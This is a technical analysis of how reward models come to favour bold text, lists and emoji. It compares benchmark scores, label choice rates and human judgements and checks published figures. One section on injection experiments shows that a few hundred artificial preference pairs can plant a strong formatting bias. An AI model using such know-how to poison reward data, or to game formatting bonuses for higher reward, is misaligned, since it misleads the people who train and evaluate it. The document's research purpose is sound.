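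ArmoRM favoured bold text in 98% of matched pairs, but it still picks the correct answer more than half the time on the Hard group, so in many cases its bonus for bold text is probably too small to outweigh a correct answer. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is as accurate as ArmoRM when styles match but almost 14 percentage points less accurate on Hard, so style must have a larger effect on its scores.

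Larger models do not reliably do better. Wang and colleagues trained three other reward models on the same Skywork pairs as their 9B model. On Hard, the one built from Gemma 2 2B scored 41.5%, the one from Gemma 2 27B scored 44.3% and the one from Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also an 8B model, scores 86.5%. Its developers selected 26 million preference pairs for the series from a pool of 40 million, so the training data probably account for most of the difference, though the training procedures may also have differed.

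The gap between Easy and Hard can shrink even if the formatting bonus stays the same. When a reward model gives the correct answer a bigger lead, the same bonus for bold text overturns fewer decisions. The best V2 models choose correctly in at least 95% of pairs with matching styles, compared with 72% for the older 27B Skywork model. ArmoRM and the V2 models could therefore give bold text the same bonus, and it would take a matched-pair test to find out.

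Overlap between training and test data could also inflate some scores. Liu and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Preference to develop a method of correcting reward models. They dropped about 10,000 of its 77,000 pairs because each shared a prompt or a run of 13 consecutive words with one of their test sets, which included RM-Bench. They do not break the number down by test set, and some shared runs may be stock phrases.

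### Five reward models on correctness and on human votes

Before applying that method, Liu and colleagues tested five open reward models on the Hard group of RM-Bench and on Arena-StyleConflict. The latter consists of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which voters chose the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. These pairs come from single-prompt English conversations with no code and a clear winner, and the researchers did not edit the responses.

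| Reward model | Hard: chat | Hard: code | Hard: maths | Hard: safety | Hard: average | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 50.7% |
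| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 50.9% | 34.1% |

These averages weight every prompt equally, while the official RM-Bench score weights the four domains equally. Weighting by prompt tends to give higher scores because a third of the prompts concern safety, where reward models do best. The V2 model's average would fall from 60.0% to 54.9% if domains were weighted equally. Weighting by prompt would raise the Gemma 2 9B model's Hard score from 42.4% to 46.0%. Skywork reports 59.7% for its 1.7B model, so its developers may have weighted by prompt too.

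In chat, all five models score the incorrect response higher in more than two thirds of Hard pairs. The V2 model has the highest overall average mainly because of its results in code and maths, and its chat score is no better than those of the two GRM models. At least one model in the newer series therefore still rewards style over accuracy in most Hard chat pairs.

The same model agrees with Arena's voters on only 22.9% of the StyleConflict pairs. Voters chose the shorter response in every pair, so a reward model that always chose the longer one would score zero, and one that chose at random would score about 50%. With 1,000 pairs the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so four of the five models clearly favour the longer response. Because every pair goes against voters' usual preference for longer responses, a matching set in which they chose the longer response would help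 to show whether the models favour length more than voters do.

A reward model's score on RM-Bench is a poor predictor of its score on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2-7B-Reward has one of the lowest chat scores on RM-Bench but by far the highest score on Arena-StyleConflict. The two responses in an RM-Bench chat pair can be nearly identical apart from a few planted errors, so little in their content can offset a difference in style. Responses in Arena pairs come from different language models and may differ in many other ways, some of which can offset a preference for length or Markdown.

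Neither test gives separate scores for bold text, lists and emoji. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues documented biases in five reward models in 2026, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, but these biases don't separate the three elements either. Wang and colleagues list them as length, uncertainty, position, sycophancy and model style. Model style might include a preference for the way particular chat models format their responses, but it would not show which formatting element raises the score.

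## Do reward models weight formatting more than the labels and people do?

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when two responses differ in little except structure, open reward models choose the more structured one about as often as people do. They did not test bold text or emoji. For those formats, the closest available comparison is between a reward model's win rates and the labels it was trained on, and this comparison is easy to misread.

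### FsfairX follows its labels

FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow-Preference, and Zhang and colleagues measured the preference for formatting in both the dataset's labels and the model. The gap is the percentage of preferred responses that use a format minus the percentage of rejected responses that use it, in percentage points. The implied choice rates are again calculated on the assumption that the formats of the two responses are independent.

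| Format | Gap in RLHFlow | Implied choice rate | FsfairX win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +4.22 | 59% | 68.5% |
| Bold | +0.66 | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | +0.26 | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative openings | +0.39 | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | −0.52 | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | −0.12 | 45% | 15% |

The four formats that are more common in preferred responses win more than half of their matched pairs, and the two that are more common in rejected responses win fewer than half. The gaps are small, but with 700,000 pairs, even the emoji gap is more than nine standard errors from zero.

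If each format were an independent coin toss, all six would match by chance once in 64 tries. Emoji and exclamation marks probably tend to appear together, so a chance match is somewhat more likely than that. The other judges provide a better check. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic match the RLHFlow labels on only four of the six formats, because both reward emoji and exclamation marks. Unlike those two judges, FsfairX penalises emoji, as its labels would lead us to expect.

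### Zephyr often goes against its labels

Zephyr's developers trained it on UltraFeedback, where the same comparison gives a different picture.

| Format | Gap in UltraFeedback | Implied choice rate | Zephyr win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +6.64 | 58% | 50% or 82% |
| Links | +0.85 | 58% | 58% |
| Bold | +0.53 | 55% | 37.5% |
| Emoji | +0.08 | 52% | 26.5% |
| Affirmative openings | −0.79 | 48% | 21% |
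| Exclamation marks | −1.46 | 48% | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its training data, as they do for FsfairX, but their own figures show otherwise. Bold text lowers Zephyr's score even though it is more common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses, and exclamation marks raise the score even though they are more common in the rejected ones. Zephyr's emoji bias also runs opposite to the labels, but the difference in the labels is only about 49 responses out of 61,135, which could be chance. Zephyr clearly matches the labels only on links and affirmative openings. FsfairX, which was trained on UltraFeedback and other collections, matches UltraFeedback's labels on four formats, more than Zephyr does.

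The mismatch is weak evidence about reward models in general, because Zephyr is a DPO policy, and extra asterisks can change its implicit reward regardless of what the labels favoured. Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on UltraFeedback pairs, and it favoured bold text, as the labels did.

### Why bold text can win more often than lists

Although bold text is much rarer than lists in RLHFlow, the labels support nearly the same bonus for each, about 0.33 for bold text and 0.38 for lists. Yet FsfairX's win rates for the two formats differ by 27 points.

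A win rate depends on how consistent the bonus is as well as how large it is. Take the 65.5% choice rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured responses. It corresponds to a margin of

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64.$$

With exactly this margin on every matched pair, a reward model would win 100% of them without exaggerating anything. If the margin varied from pair to pair, the win rate would be lower. Here are three invented reward models whose margins follow a normal distribution:

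| Average margin | Standard deviation | Win rate | Average predicted choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 100% | 65.5% |
| 0.69 | 0.55 | 89.5% | about 65.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 89.4% | about 84% |

The last two have practically the same win rate, but only the one with an average margin of 3.0 exaggerates the labels.

The same arithmetic can explain FsfairX's win rates. Suppose FsfairX added 0.33 to the reward on average for bold text, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.43 on average for lists, with a standard deviation of 0.9. It would then favour bold text in about 95% of matched pairs and lists in about 68%, while predicting choice rates of 58% and 59%. This would reproduce the published win rates without any amplification, even though lists would have the larger average bonus. We don't know whether FsfairX's margins look like this, because Zhang and colleagues report which version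 won but not by how much.

Margins can also be large because of the loss function. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares several versions of the Bradley–Terry loss for data in which annotators also recorded how much better the preferred response was. One version subtracts that rating, $m$, from the reward difference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)-m\big).$$

If $m$ is always 1 and the choice rate for a format is 65.5%, the best-fitting bonus rises from 0.64 to about 1.12. Interpreting 1.12 as an ordinary Bradley–Terry margin would give a predicted choice rate of 75%. The loss would cause this excess for every feature that predicts the label, not just formatting.

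### A test for amplification

A sound test compares the reward model's predicted probabilities with the choice rate in the labels, using ordinary preference pairs in which only one response has the format. For each such pair $i$, let $P_i$ be the predicted probability that the formatted response is preferred.

The Bradley–Terry loss gives a reason to expect the average of these predictions to equal the choice rate. Lambert describes reward-model training as maximum likelihood. Suppose that the reward includes a bonus $b$ for the format, along with everything else the model has learned. At the best-fitting value of $b$, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. Each pair that the formatted response won contributes $1-P_i$ to that derivative, and each pair that it lost contributes $-P_i$. If it won $w$ of $n$ pairs, then

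$$w-\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i=\frac{w}{n}.$$

This holds however much the responses differ in content, because each prediction reflects the content too. An average prediction well above the choice rate, preferably on pairs held out of training, would therefore show that the reward model overestimates how often the formatted response wins.

Researchers already run this kind of check on reward models as a whole. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' interactions with chatbots, converts each score difference into a confidence with

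$$\sigma(a\times\text{score difference}+b),$$

where $b$ is now just a constant. It fits $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs in RM-Bench's Normal group and uses the other half to see whether confidence matches accuracy. Rescaling of this kind is useful because, as Sun and colleagues note, neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. Without it, a reward model that overstated every difference would seem to have a particular weakness for bold text.

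*WildReward*'s check pools all pairs, so it would miss a reward model that was overconfident about bold text and underconfident about everything else. Splitting the held-out pairs by format would reveal this. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues report the predicted probabilities needed for this test, so their win rates cannot show whether the models favour formatting more than the labels do.

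A reward model that passed this test could still favour formatting more than people do. If bold text mostly accompanies better content, the model could reward the bold text itself and predict the labels correctly on average. To detect that, researchers have to show people pairs of responses that differ only in formatting and ask which they prefer.

### What people chose when only the structure changed

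Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features of responses: structure, length, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For structure, jargon and length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question and was then told to rewrite its answer to increase the feature, for example by making it "more structured". It then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. The researchers followed Reber and colleagues in comparing the two rewrites, so that GPT-4o's incidental changes would appear in both.

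In the example of structure, a sentence listing three benefits of exercise becomes "The benefits of exercise are:" followed by three numbered items, and the wording also changes slightly.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They could choose either response or a tie and had to explain their choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required knowledge of language-processing research.

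The four reward models were Skywork-Reward models built from Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and GRM models built from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. All four were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. The results below are averages across the four models, and a dash means the paper gives no figure in its text.

| Feature | Choice rate in labels | People's majority, rewritten pairs | Reward models, rewritten pairs | Pairs where model and majority disagree |
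|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | Equal to the models' rate | 89.5% | 12.6% to about 15% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Length | – | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Vagueness | – | – | About 61% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | – | About 50% | Below people's rate | 40.6% |

Structure is the only one of the five features that reward models and people preferred at the same rate. Reward models preferred longer answers, and answers with more jargon, far more often than people did. The paper reports disagreement on structure as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another, compared with an average of 39.4% over all five features.

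The models and the people favoured structure at equal rates, but not necessarily in the same pairs. If each had independently picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed on about 19%. The actual figure is only a little lower, and with 100 pairs its standard error is about 3.5 points. So there is good evidence that reward models favour structure about as often as people do, but little evidence that they identify which answers benefit from it. Some of the disagreement must also come from the human verdicts, many of which were split.

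The paper's headline correlations don't show this exception because they are averaged over all five features. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked features that the models liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, which ignores the difference in sign. The average is also a poor guide to formatting, because it combines structure, which people strongly favoured, with jargon, which they disliked.

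### Single choices and majority votes

People preferred the structured version in about 90% of rewritten pairs, but structured responses won 65.5% of the training pairs in which only one response was structured. The way the votes were counted may explain at least half of that difference.

The 65.5% is a share of individual preference labels, while the 90% is a share of majority votes by three-person panels. Majority voting makes a moderate preference look stronger. If every participant had an 80% chance of choosing the structured version in any pair, panels of three would choose it about 90% of the time.

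The published agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how individuals voted. After removing ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 95 structure pairs with an agreement rate of 80.7%, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies the panels were unanimous on about 42% of pairs. If the panels favoured structure 90% of the time and every dissenter chose the other response rather than a tie, individuals chose the structured version 71% to 77% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.9 to 1.2.

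A reward model gives the same scores every time, and even a small lead counts as a full win, so its win rate is more like a panel's verdict than an individual's choice. It is therefore reasonable to compare the model's 89.5% with the panels' 90%, but not with the labels' 65.5%. The 24-point difference between the model and the labels doesn't measure how much the model amplifies their preference for formatting.

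### Do the labels understate people's liking for lists?

Individuals still seem to have favoured structure more in the rewritten pairs than annotators did in the training data. The models may have learned a stronger preference than their labels contain, and it may match the panels' preference only by chance. Or the labels may understate how much people like lists, because ordinary responses also differ in content, which often decides the choice.

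Ordinary differences in content could easily have this effect. If structure adds 1.05 to a response's score with people, they choose the structured response in 74% of matched pairs. In ordinary pairs, unrelated differences in score with a standard deviation of about 2 would lower that rate to 65.5%, and differences that large are plausible when one answer is wrong. A reward model could then correctly learn a bonus for structure larger than the 0.64 that the labels seem to support.

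The mix of prompts may lower the rate further. The Skywork data include examples from WildGuard, a safety dataset. If lists are more common in its rejected responses, as they are among RewardBench's safety prompts, these examples would lower the overall choice rate for lists regardless of what readers prefer on everyday questions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues lean towards amplification in their general conclusions. They note that people's preference for structure was positively correlated with the labels in the training data and substantially more so in the rewritten pairs, and they suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Part of the increase is mechanical, however. If a share $s$ of pairs differ in structure and the structured response wins a share $c$ of those, the correlation is

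$$\sqrt{s}\,(2c-1),$$

provided that each response is equally likely to come first. With a choice rate of 65.5%, this is 0.31 if every pair differs in structure, as in the rewritten set, but about 0.16 if only a quarter do. The correlation would double with no change in anyone's taste.

Jargon fits even less well with the idea that reward models amplify preferences in their training labels. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, but the reward models chose them in only 47.5% of rewritten pairs. The models still chose jargon more often than people, who chose it 20.9% of the time, perhaps because technical language in natural responses often accompanies a more expert answer.

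The evidence favours the view that natural labels understate people's taste for structure, but it is weaker than the near-identical rates suggest. The instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the responses, which may have made them care more about lists than an ordinary reader would. One-sentence questions may also suit lists better than most requests do. Finally, where the appendix should give the prompt for removing structure, it repeats the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, because that prompt would have left the structure in both responses, and such a strong preference for one of them would then be hard to explain.

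### Whose preferences are in the Skywork labels?

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the 65.5% to human annotators, but the Skywork collection combines datasets with different origins. People labelled HelpSteer2, one of its sources, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* analyses their ratings. Another source, OffsetBias, was built to correct known biases in automated judges, so its labels may reflect a design decision more than a reader's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report what share of the 2,500 sampled pairs came from each source.

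The 65.5% is therefore best treated as a property of the training labels, not a measurement of human taste. The test for amplification is unaffected, because it only checks whether a reward model favours formatting more than its labels do, whoever made them. But some of the labels may not have come from people, which is another possible reason why they differ from the Prolific participants' choices.

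### Bold text and emoji

Amplification is harder to rule out for bold text than for lists. Arena voters showed almost no preference for bold text once LMSYS controlled for length, yet most of the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured it almost every time. Only the size of the judges' margins would show whether this is amplification. Bold text would be the easiest format to test on people, because the versions with and without it can have identical wording.

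FsfairX has learned to penalise emoji, which Arena's voters don't seem to dislike. Its training labels also disfavour emoji, so the model could match its labels exactly and still penalise emoji more than those voters would.

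## How few biased examples are enough to create the preference?

A few hundred artificial pairs can give a reward model a strong preference for bold text, and 100 can give it a clear preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues showed this by deleting formatted responses from a dataset, then adding a known number of pairs in which the formatted version always won. Ordinary preference pairs seldom look like these, so the experiment shows only how little data can be enough. Measuring the effect of ordinary labels requires training on unaltered data.

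### The injection experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback answers whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than 1.0, so each pair had a fairly clear winner. They removed the pairs that contained bold text or lists and trained a baseline reward model on the rest.

They made the biased pairs in the same way as their 200 test pairs, then labelled the original response as preferred and the copy without the format as rejected. Nobody judged which version was better, so the labels don't reflect anyone's preferences.

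Each reward model began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and was trained for one pass over the mixture in batches of 128 pairs, so each biased pair was used only once. The table below shows the win rates on matched pairs. The number of pairs and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Biased pairs added | Published dose | Bold win rate | List win rate | Share of the mixture if 30,800 other pairs remained |
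|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 57.5% | 51.0% | – |
| 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% | 0.32% |
| 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 0.81% |
| 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% | 1.60% |
| 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% | 3.14% |

It takes fewer biased pairs to create a preference for lists than for bold text. The first 100 pairs raise the preference for lists by 20.5 points, and going to 1,000 pairs adds only eight more, for a total of 28.5. For bold text, the effect of 100 pairs is no larger than the sampling error of about 3.5 points, and most of the rise comes between 250 and 500 pairs.

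One reward model can learn to prefer both bold text and lists. After training on 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs, it favoured bold text in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%, close to the results for each format alone. Zhang and colleagues used more list pairs because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when they added equal numbers of each.

The test was easier because the biased pairs and the test pairs were made by the same procedure. Turning a list into prose can leave traces, such as a run of unconnected short sentences. A reward model could partly learn to penalise those traces, which would raise the win rate for lists without strengthening the model's preference for lists themselves. Deleting the asterisks from bold text leaves far fewer traces, so the rise for bold text is harder to explain this way.

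### What are the doses a percentage of?

Multiplying the published shares of biased examples by 71,600 gives 100.2, 250.6, 501.2 and 1,002.4 pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore almost certainly added 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs and calculated each share by dividing by 71,600.

The total of 71,600 pairs may be too large, however. The paper gives it right after describing the filter on scores and mentions the deletion of formatted pairs only later, so it is probably the count before deletion. In another experiment, deleting pairs with either format removed 57% of the data. The same loss here would leave about 30,800 pairs, and every dose would be about 2.3 times its published share.

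The paper's main claim about this experiment is that biased data creates a significant bias even when it makes up less than 1% of the mixture. With the smaller total, this would still be true of lists, since 100 pairs would be 0.32% of the mixture. For bold text, the largest amount tested below 1% would be 250 pairs, which produced a win rate of 66%. The 88% win rate would require 1.6% biased data.

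The number of biased pairs probably matters more than their share of the data. The remaining UltraFeedback pairs contain no bold text, so they don't directly counteract a bonus for it. Adding another 30,000 such pairs would halve the biased share without providing any counterexamples.

### Why does one matched pair teach so much?

During training, each pair changes the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction that reduces the Bradley–Terry loss. If $d=r(y_c)-r(y_r)$ is the preferred response's lead, the gradient of the loss for that pair is

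$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big).$$

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) call $1-\sigma(d)$ the prediction error. It is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores and 0.12 when the preferred one leads by 2. The rest of the expression gives the direction in which the parameters must move to widen the gap between the two scores.

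A simplified reward model shows what this means for a matched pair. Suppose the model's internal state at the end of a response is the sum of a content part $c$ and a format part $f$, and the reward is a weighted sum of its elements, $w\cdot h$. The bold response has the state $c+f$ and the plain one has $c$. With learning rate $\eta$, one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big[(c+f)-c\big]=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,f.$$

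When the two answers in a pair differ only in format, their content cancels, so the model can reduce its loss only by giving more weight to the format. In an ordinary pair, the answers also differ in facts, length, tone and other features, and most of the change goes towards those. In a real reward model the cancellation is only approximate, because training adjusts the model's internal states as well as its final weights.

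The learned preference also carries over to other subjects. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses reward models that compute a score from an internal state. Training such a model on a pair raises the score of an unrelated response if the model's internal state for that response is aligned with its state for the preferred one. If bold text shifts the state in a similar direction in every answer, training on a pair where the bold answer is preferred also raises the scores of bold answers on other subjects. These updates accumulate because they point in a similar direction. Five hundred equal steps in one direction cover a distance of 500 steps, while 500 in random directions typically cover about 22.

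Xie and colleagues also describe an effect that works against matched pairs. The size of a training step depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the model's internal states for the two responses. Among pairs with nearly the same error, they found larger gradients when the responses were further apart. Two answers that differ by four asterisks are probably very close together, so each matched pair should produce a small step. But that step is almost entirely about formatting, and the next matched pair repeats it.

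The first 100 pairs may have increased the preference for lists much more than the preference for bold text because turning a list into prose changes more of the text than deleting asterisks does, so each list pair should produce a larger step. Bold text may have overtaken lists at 500 pairs because removing it makes the same small change every time, whereas removing a list changes each answer differently. Nobody has tested either explanation.

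A correction proposed by Xie and colleagues could also make a reward model more sensitive to injected formatting. Their method gives more weight to pairs of answers whose internal states are close together, to help the model learn from answers that differ by one decisive mistake. A pair that differs only in bold text would also gain weight, because its internal states would be close together too.

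### Why it matters that the labels never disagree

In the biased pairs, the formatted response always wins, so under the Bradley–Terry loss a larger bonus for formatting always fits the labels better. As the bonus for bold text grows from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the prediction error on these pairs falls from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. The error never reaches zero, so every further pair pushes the bonus higher. The bonus stopped growing when training ended after a single pass.

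With ordinary labels, the bonus for bold text would have stopped growing much sooner. In UltraFeedback, bold text is chosen an estimated 55% of the time, and a bonus of 0.2 reproduces that rate. If the bonus rises above 0.2, the pairs that bold text lost lower it more than the pairs it won raise it.

The injected models also did not amplify the preference in their labels. After the deletions, the only remaining pairs with the format were those in which the formatted response won, so the data supported a larger bonus than any of the models could have learned. The experiment shows that the models learned quickly from a perfectly consistent signal.

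Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of a less consistent signal in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and varied both the share of the data with the phrase and how often it went into the preferred response. They then tested a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response.

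| Share of data with the phrase | Phrase in the preferred response | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Accuracy with the phrase in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% of the time | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| 20% | 70% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

Whether the reward model favoured or penalised the phrase depended on the labels. Adding the phrase to the rejected response made the model more accurate if the phrase had usually marked rejected responses, and less accurate if it had usually marked preferred ones. The loss in accuracy was modest, at less than seven points even when the phrase appeared in 80% of the data and responses containing it were chosen 70% of the time.

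A choice rate of 70% supports a bonus of about 0.85, which changes which response wins only when the better response leads by less than that. These accuracies are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' win rates, because the responses here also differ in content, and a consistent bonus of 0.85 could still win every matched pair.

### How strong a preference do ordinary pairs create?

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on unaltered UltraFeedback pairs preferred bold text in 89.0% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted the pairs with either format, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, neither of which is distinguishable from no preference.

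This is good evidence that the reward model learned its preference from the formatted pairs in UltraFeedback. The chat model it started from uses bold text and lists freely in its own answers, so the preference could have survived without those pairs.

Deletion also made the training set 57% smaller, which could weaken a preference by itself. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the fall is due to lost data, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Lost data is unlikely to explain the fall for lists, because a random 43% of the pairs would still contain thousands with a list in only one response. It is a more plausible explanation for bold text, which is much rarer.

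Zhang and colleagues also describe the baseline in the injection experiment and the reward model trained after deletion in the same way, yet the baseline favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs and the other model in 49.0%. Their results for lists differ by only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% as evidence that deleting formatted pairs does not fully remove the preference for bold text, but the 49.0% they report later contradicts this.

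The 8.5-point difference equals the reported gain from 250 biased bold pairs. If two training runs of the same kind can differ that much, the results for 100 and 250 bold pairs are weak evidence of an effect. The rise to 88% at 500 bold pairs and the rise for lists at 100 pairs are too large to dismiss for this reason.

### Comparing ordinary pairs with injected ones

A rough count may explain why ordinary labels produced win rates as high as the artificial ones did. At the start of training, the prediction error is near 0.5 on every pair, so each pair that bold text wins raises its bonus by about as much as each pair it loses lowers it. The bonus therefore depends at this stage on how many more pairs bold text wins than loses.

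In UltraFeedback, bold text is 0.53 percentage points more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Over 71,600 pairs, that difference amounts to about 380 more preferred than rejected responses with bold text. The same calculation for lists gives about 4,750.

| | Surplus of wins for the format | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text, injected pairs | 500 | 88.0% |
| Bold text, ordinary pairs | about 380 | 89.0% |
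| Lists, injected pairs | 1,000 | 79.5% |
| Lists, ordinary pairs | about 4,750 | 92.5% |

For bold text, similar surpluses of wins over losses go with nearly identical win rates, although the surplus in ordinary pairs is the difference between roughly 2,200 wins and 1,820 losses. Those counts assume that the formats of the two responses are independent. The agreement in win rates could be partly luck. The percentages come from a version of UltraFeedback with 61,135 pairs, and requiring a score gap above 1.0 may change them. In ordinary pairs, bold text can also get credit for better content that happens to accompany it.

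Equal win rates can come from different bonuses. The ordinary labels limit the bonus for bold text to around 0.2 if nothing else is involved, but the injected labels do not cap it. Zhang and colleagues do not report margins, so the 89% could come from a reward model that matches a weak preference in the labels or from one that exaggerates it.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Li and colleagues describe the same 71,600 pairs, of which 0.7% were biased towards bold text and 1.4% towards lists. They report that a standard reward model then favoured bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%.

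Those figures almost certainly come from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper. Li and colleagues compare their own method with three reward models from that paper, giving two win rates and four accuracy scores for each, and all 18 numbers match the earlier ones exactly. Li and colleagues say that they trained their reward models from Llama 3.1 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 and used 1 × 10⁻⁶. Retraining with those differences would have changed at least some of the results. Only the figures for Li and colleagues' own method of reducing the preference are new.

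Li and colleagues also attribute the numbers to the wrong data. In the original paper, 89.0% and 92.5% are the results for the reward model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, with no artificial pairs added. The mixture Li and colleagues describe gave 83.0% and 80.0% when Zhang and colleagues added it to the filtered data. A reader who relied on the later paper would count one measurement twice and attribute a preference learned from ordinary labels to 1,500 artificial pairs.

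*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes sets of a similar size, 528 to 811 pairs, for correcting biases rather than creating them in three reward models, including FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote each rejected response to contain the bias, and a judge checked that the preferred response was still better in substance. A model should learn less about the bias from these pairs than from Zhang and colleagues' pairs, because it can also reduce its loss by recognising the better content. However, the training was much more intensive, with three passes over the data and a learning rate 20 times theirs, so the two experiments can't be compared by number of pairs alone.

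For emoji, there seems to be no published dose experiment at all. Zhang and colleagues limited theirs to bold text and lists for simplicity.

FsfairX is weak evidence that a small share of biased examples might be enough. In its training data, RLHFlow-Preference, rejected responses with emoji outnumber preferred ones by about 840 in 700,000 pairs. That is slightly less than the smallest share of biased examples that Zhang and colleagues added, yet FsfairX scores the emoji version lower in 85% of matched pairs. It may be penalising a chatty tone rather than emoji, though, and far more of the pairs could have trained it to do that. Adding 100, 250 and 500 matched emoji pairs to UltraFeedback would be a cleaner test, since the existing labels favour emoji by only about 57 pairs in 71,600 and would hardly affect the result.

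## How readily do policies trained on these rewards adopt the formats?

The same reward model can change a policy's formatting slightly or substantially, depending on how developers use it. Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model towards bold text and lists by adding artificial pairs to its training data. When they used it to select the best of 256 responses from a chat model, the share with bold text rose by nine percentage points. When they used it to guide three rounds of DPO on a different model, the share of answers with bold text rose from almost none to more than a quarter.

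### Picking the best of 256 responses

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 805 AlpacaEval prompts and about 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Without selection, 42.8% of responses contained bold text and 57.1% contained a list. When they used the reward model biased towards both formats to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, the figures rose to 51.9% and 64.4%.

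In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues give separate results for the two sets of prompts and for three other reward models.

| Reward model choosing from 256 | Bold: AlpacaEval | Bold: UltraFeedback | Lists: AlpacaEval | Lists: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one response) | 53.6% | 38.7% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| Trained without formatted pairs | 60.5% | 42.3% | 69.9% | 55.5% |
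| 500 bold pairs added | 65.8% | 45.5% | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 list pairs added | 59.4% | 42.9% | 71.7% | 60.1% |
| Both added | 59.1% | 49.5% | 72.7% | 61.9% |

The reward model trained without formatted pairs also selects more bold text and lists. Across both sets of prompts, its increase in bold text is about half that of the doubly biased model, and its increase in lists is just under a third. On AlpacaEval, it selects bold text slightly more often than the doubly biased model, but the 1.4-point gap is within sampling error for 805 prompts. The artificial pairs therefore explain only part of the increase.

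### Why a strong preference has a modest effect

The doubly biased reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of matched pairs, so a much larger increase might seem likely. Suppose a reward model always preferred a bold response to a plain one, whatever they said, and that each response had an independent 42.8% chance of containing bold text. Best-of-4 sampling would then return a plain response only if all four candidates were plain, and the share with bold text would be

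$$1-(1-0.428)^4\approx 89\%.$$

The observed share was 51.9%, even with 256 candidates.

Part of the difference arises because bold text clusters by prompt. A request for a study plan may be far more likely to produce bold headings than a simple sum, which almost never does. If 40% of prompts produced bold text 90% of the time and the rest produced it 11.3% of the time, the average would still be 42.8%. But a reward model that always chose a bold response when one was available would reach only 63% with four candidates, because many prompts would yield four plain responses.

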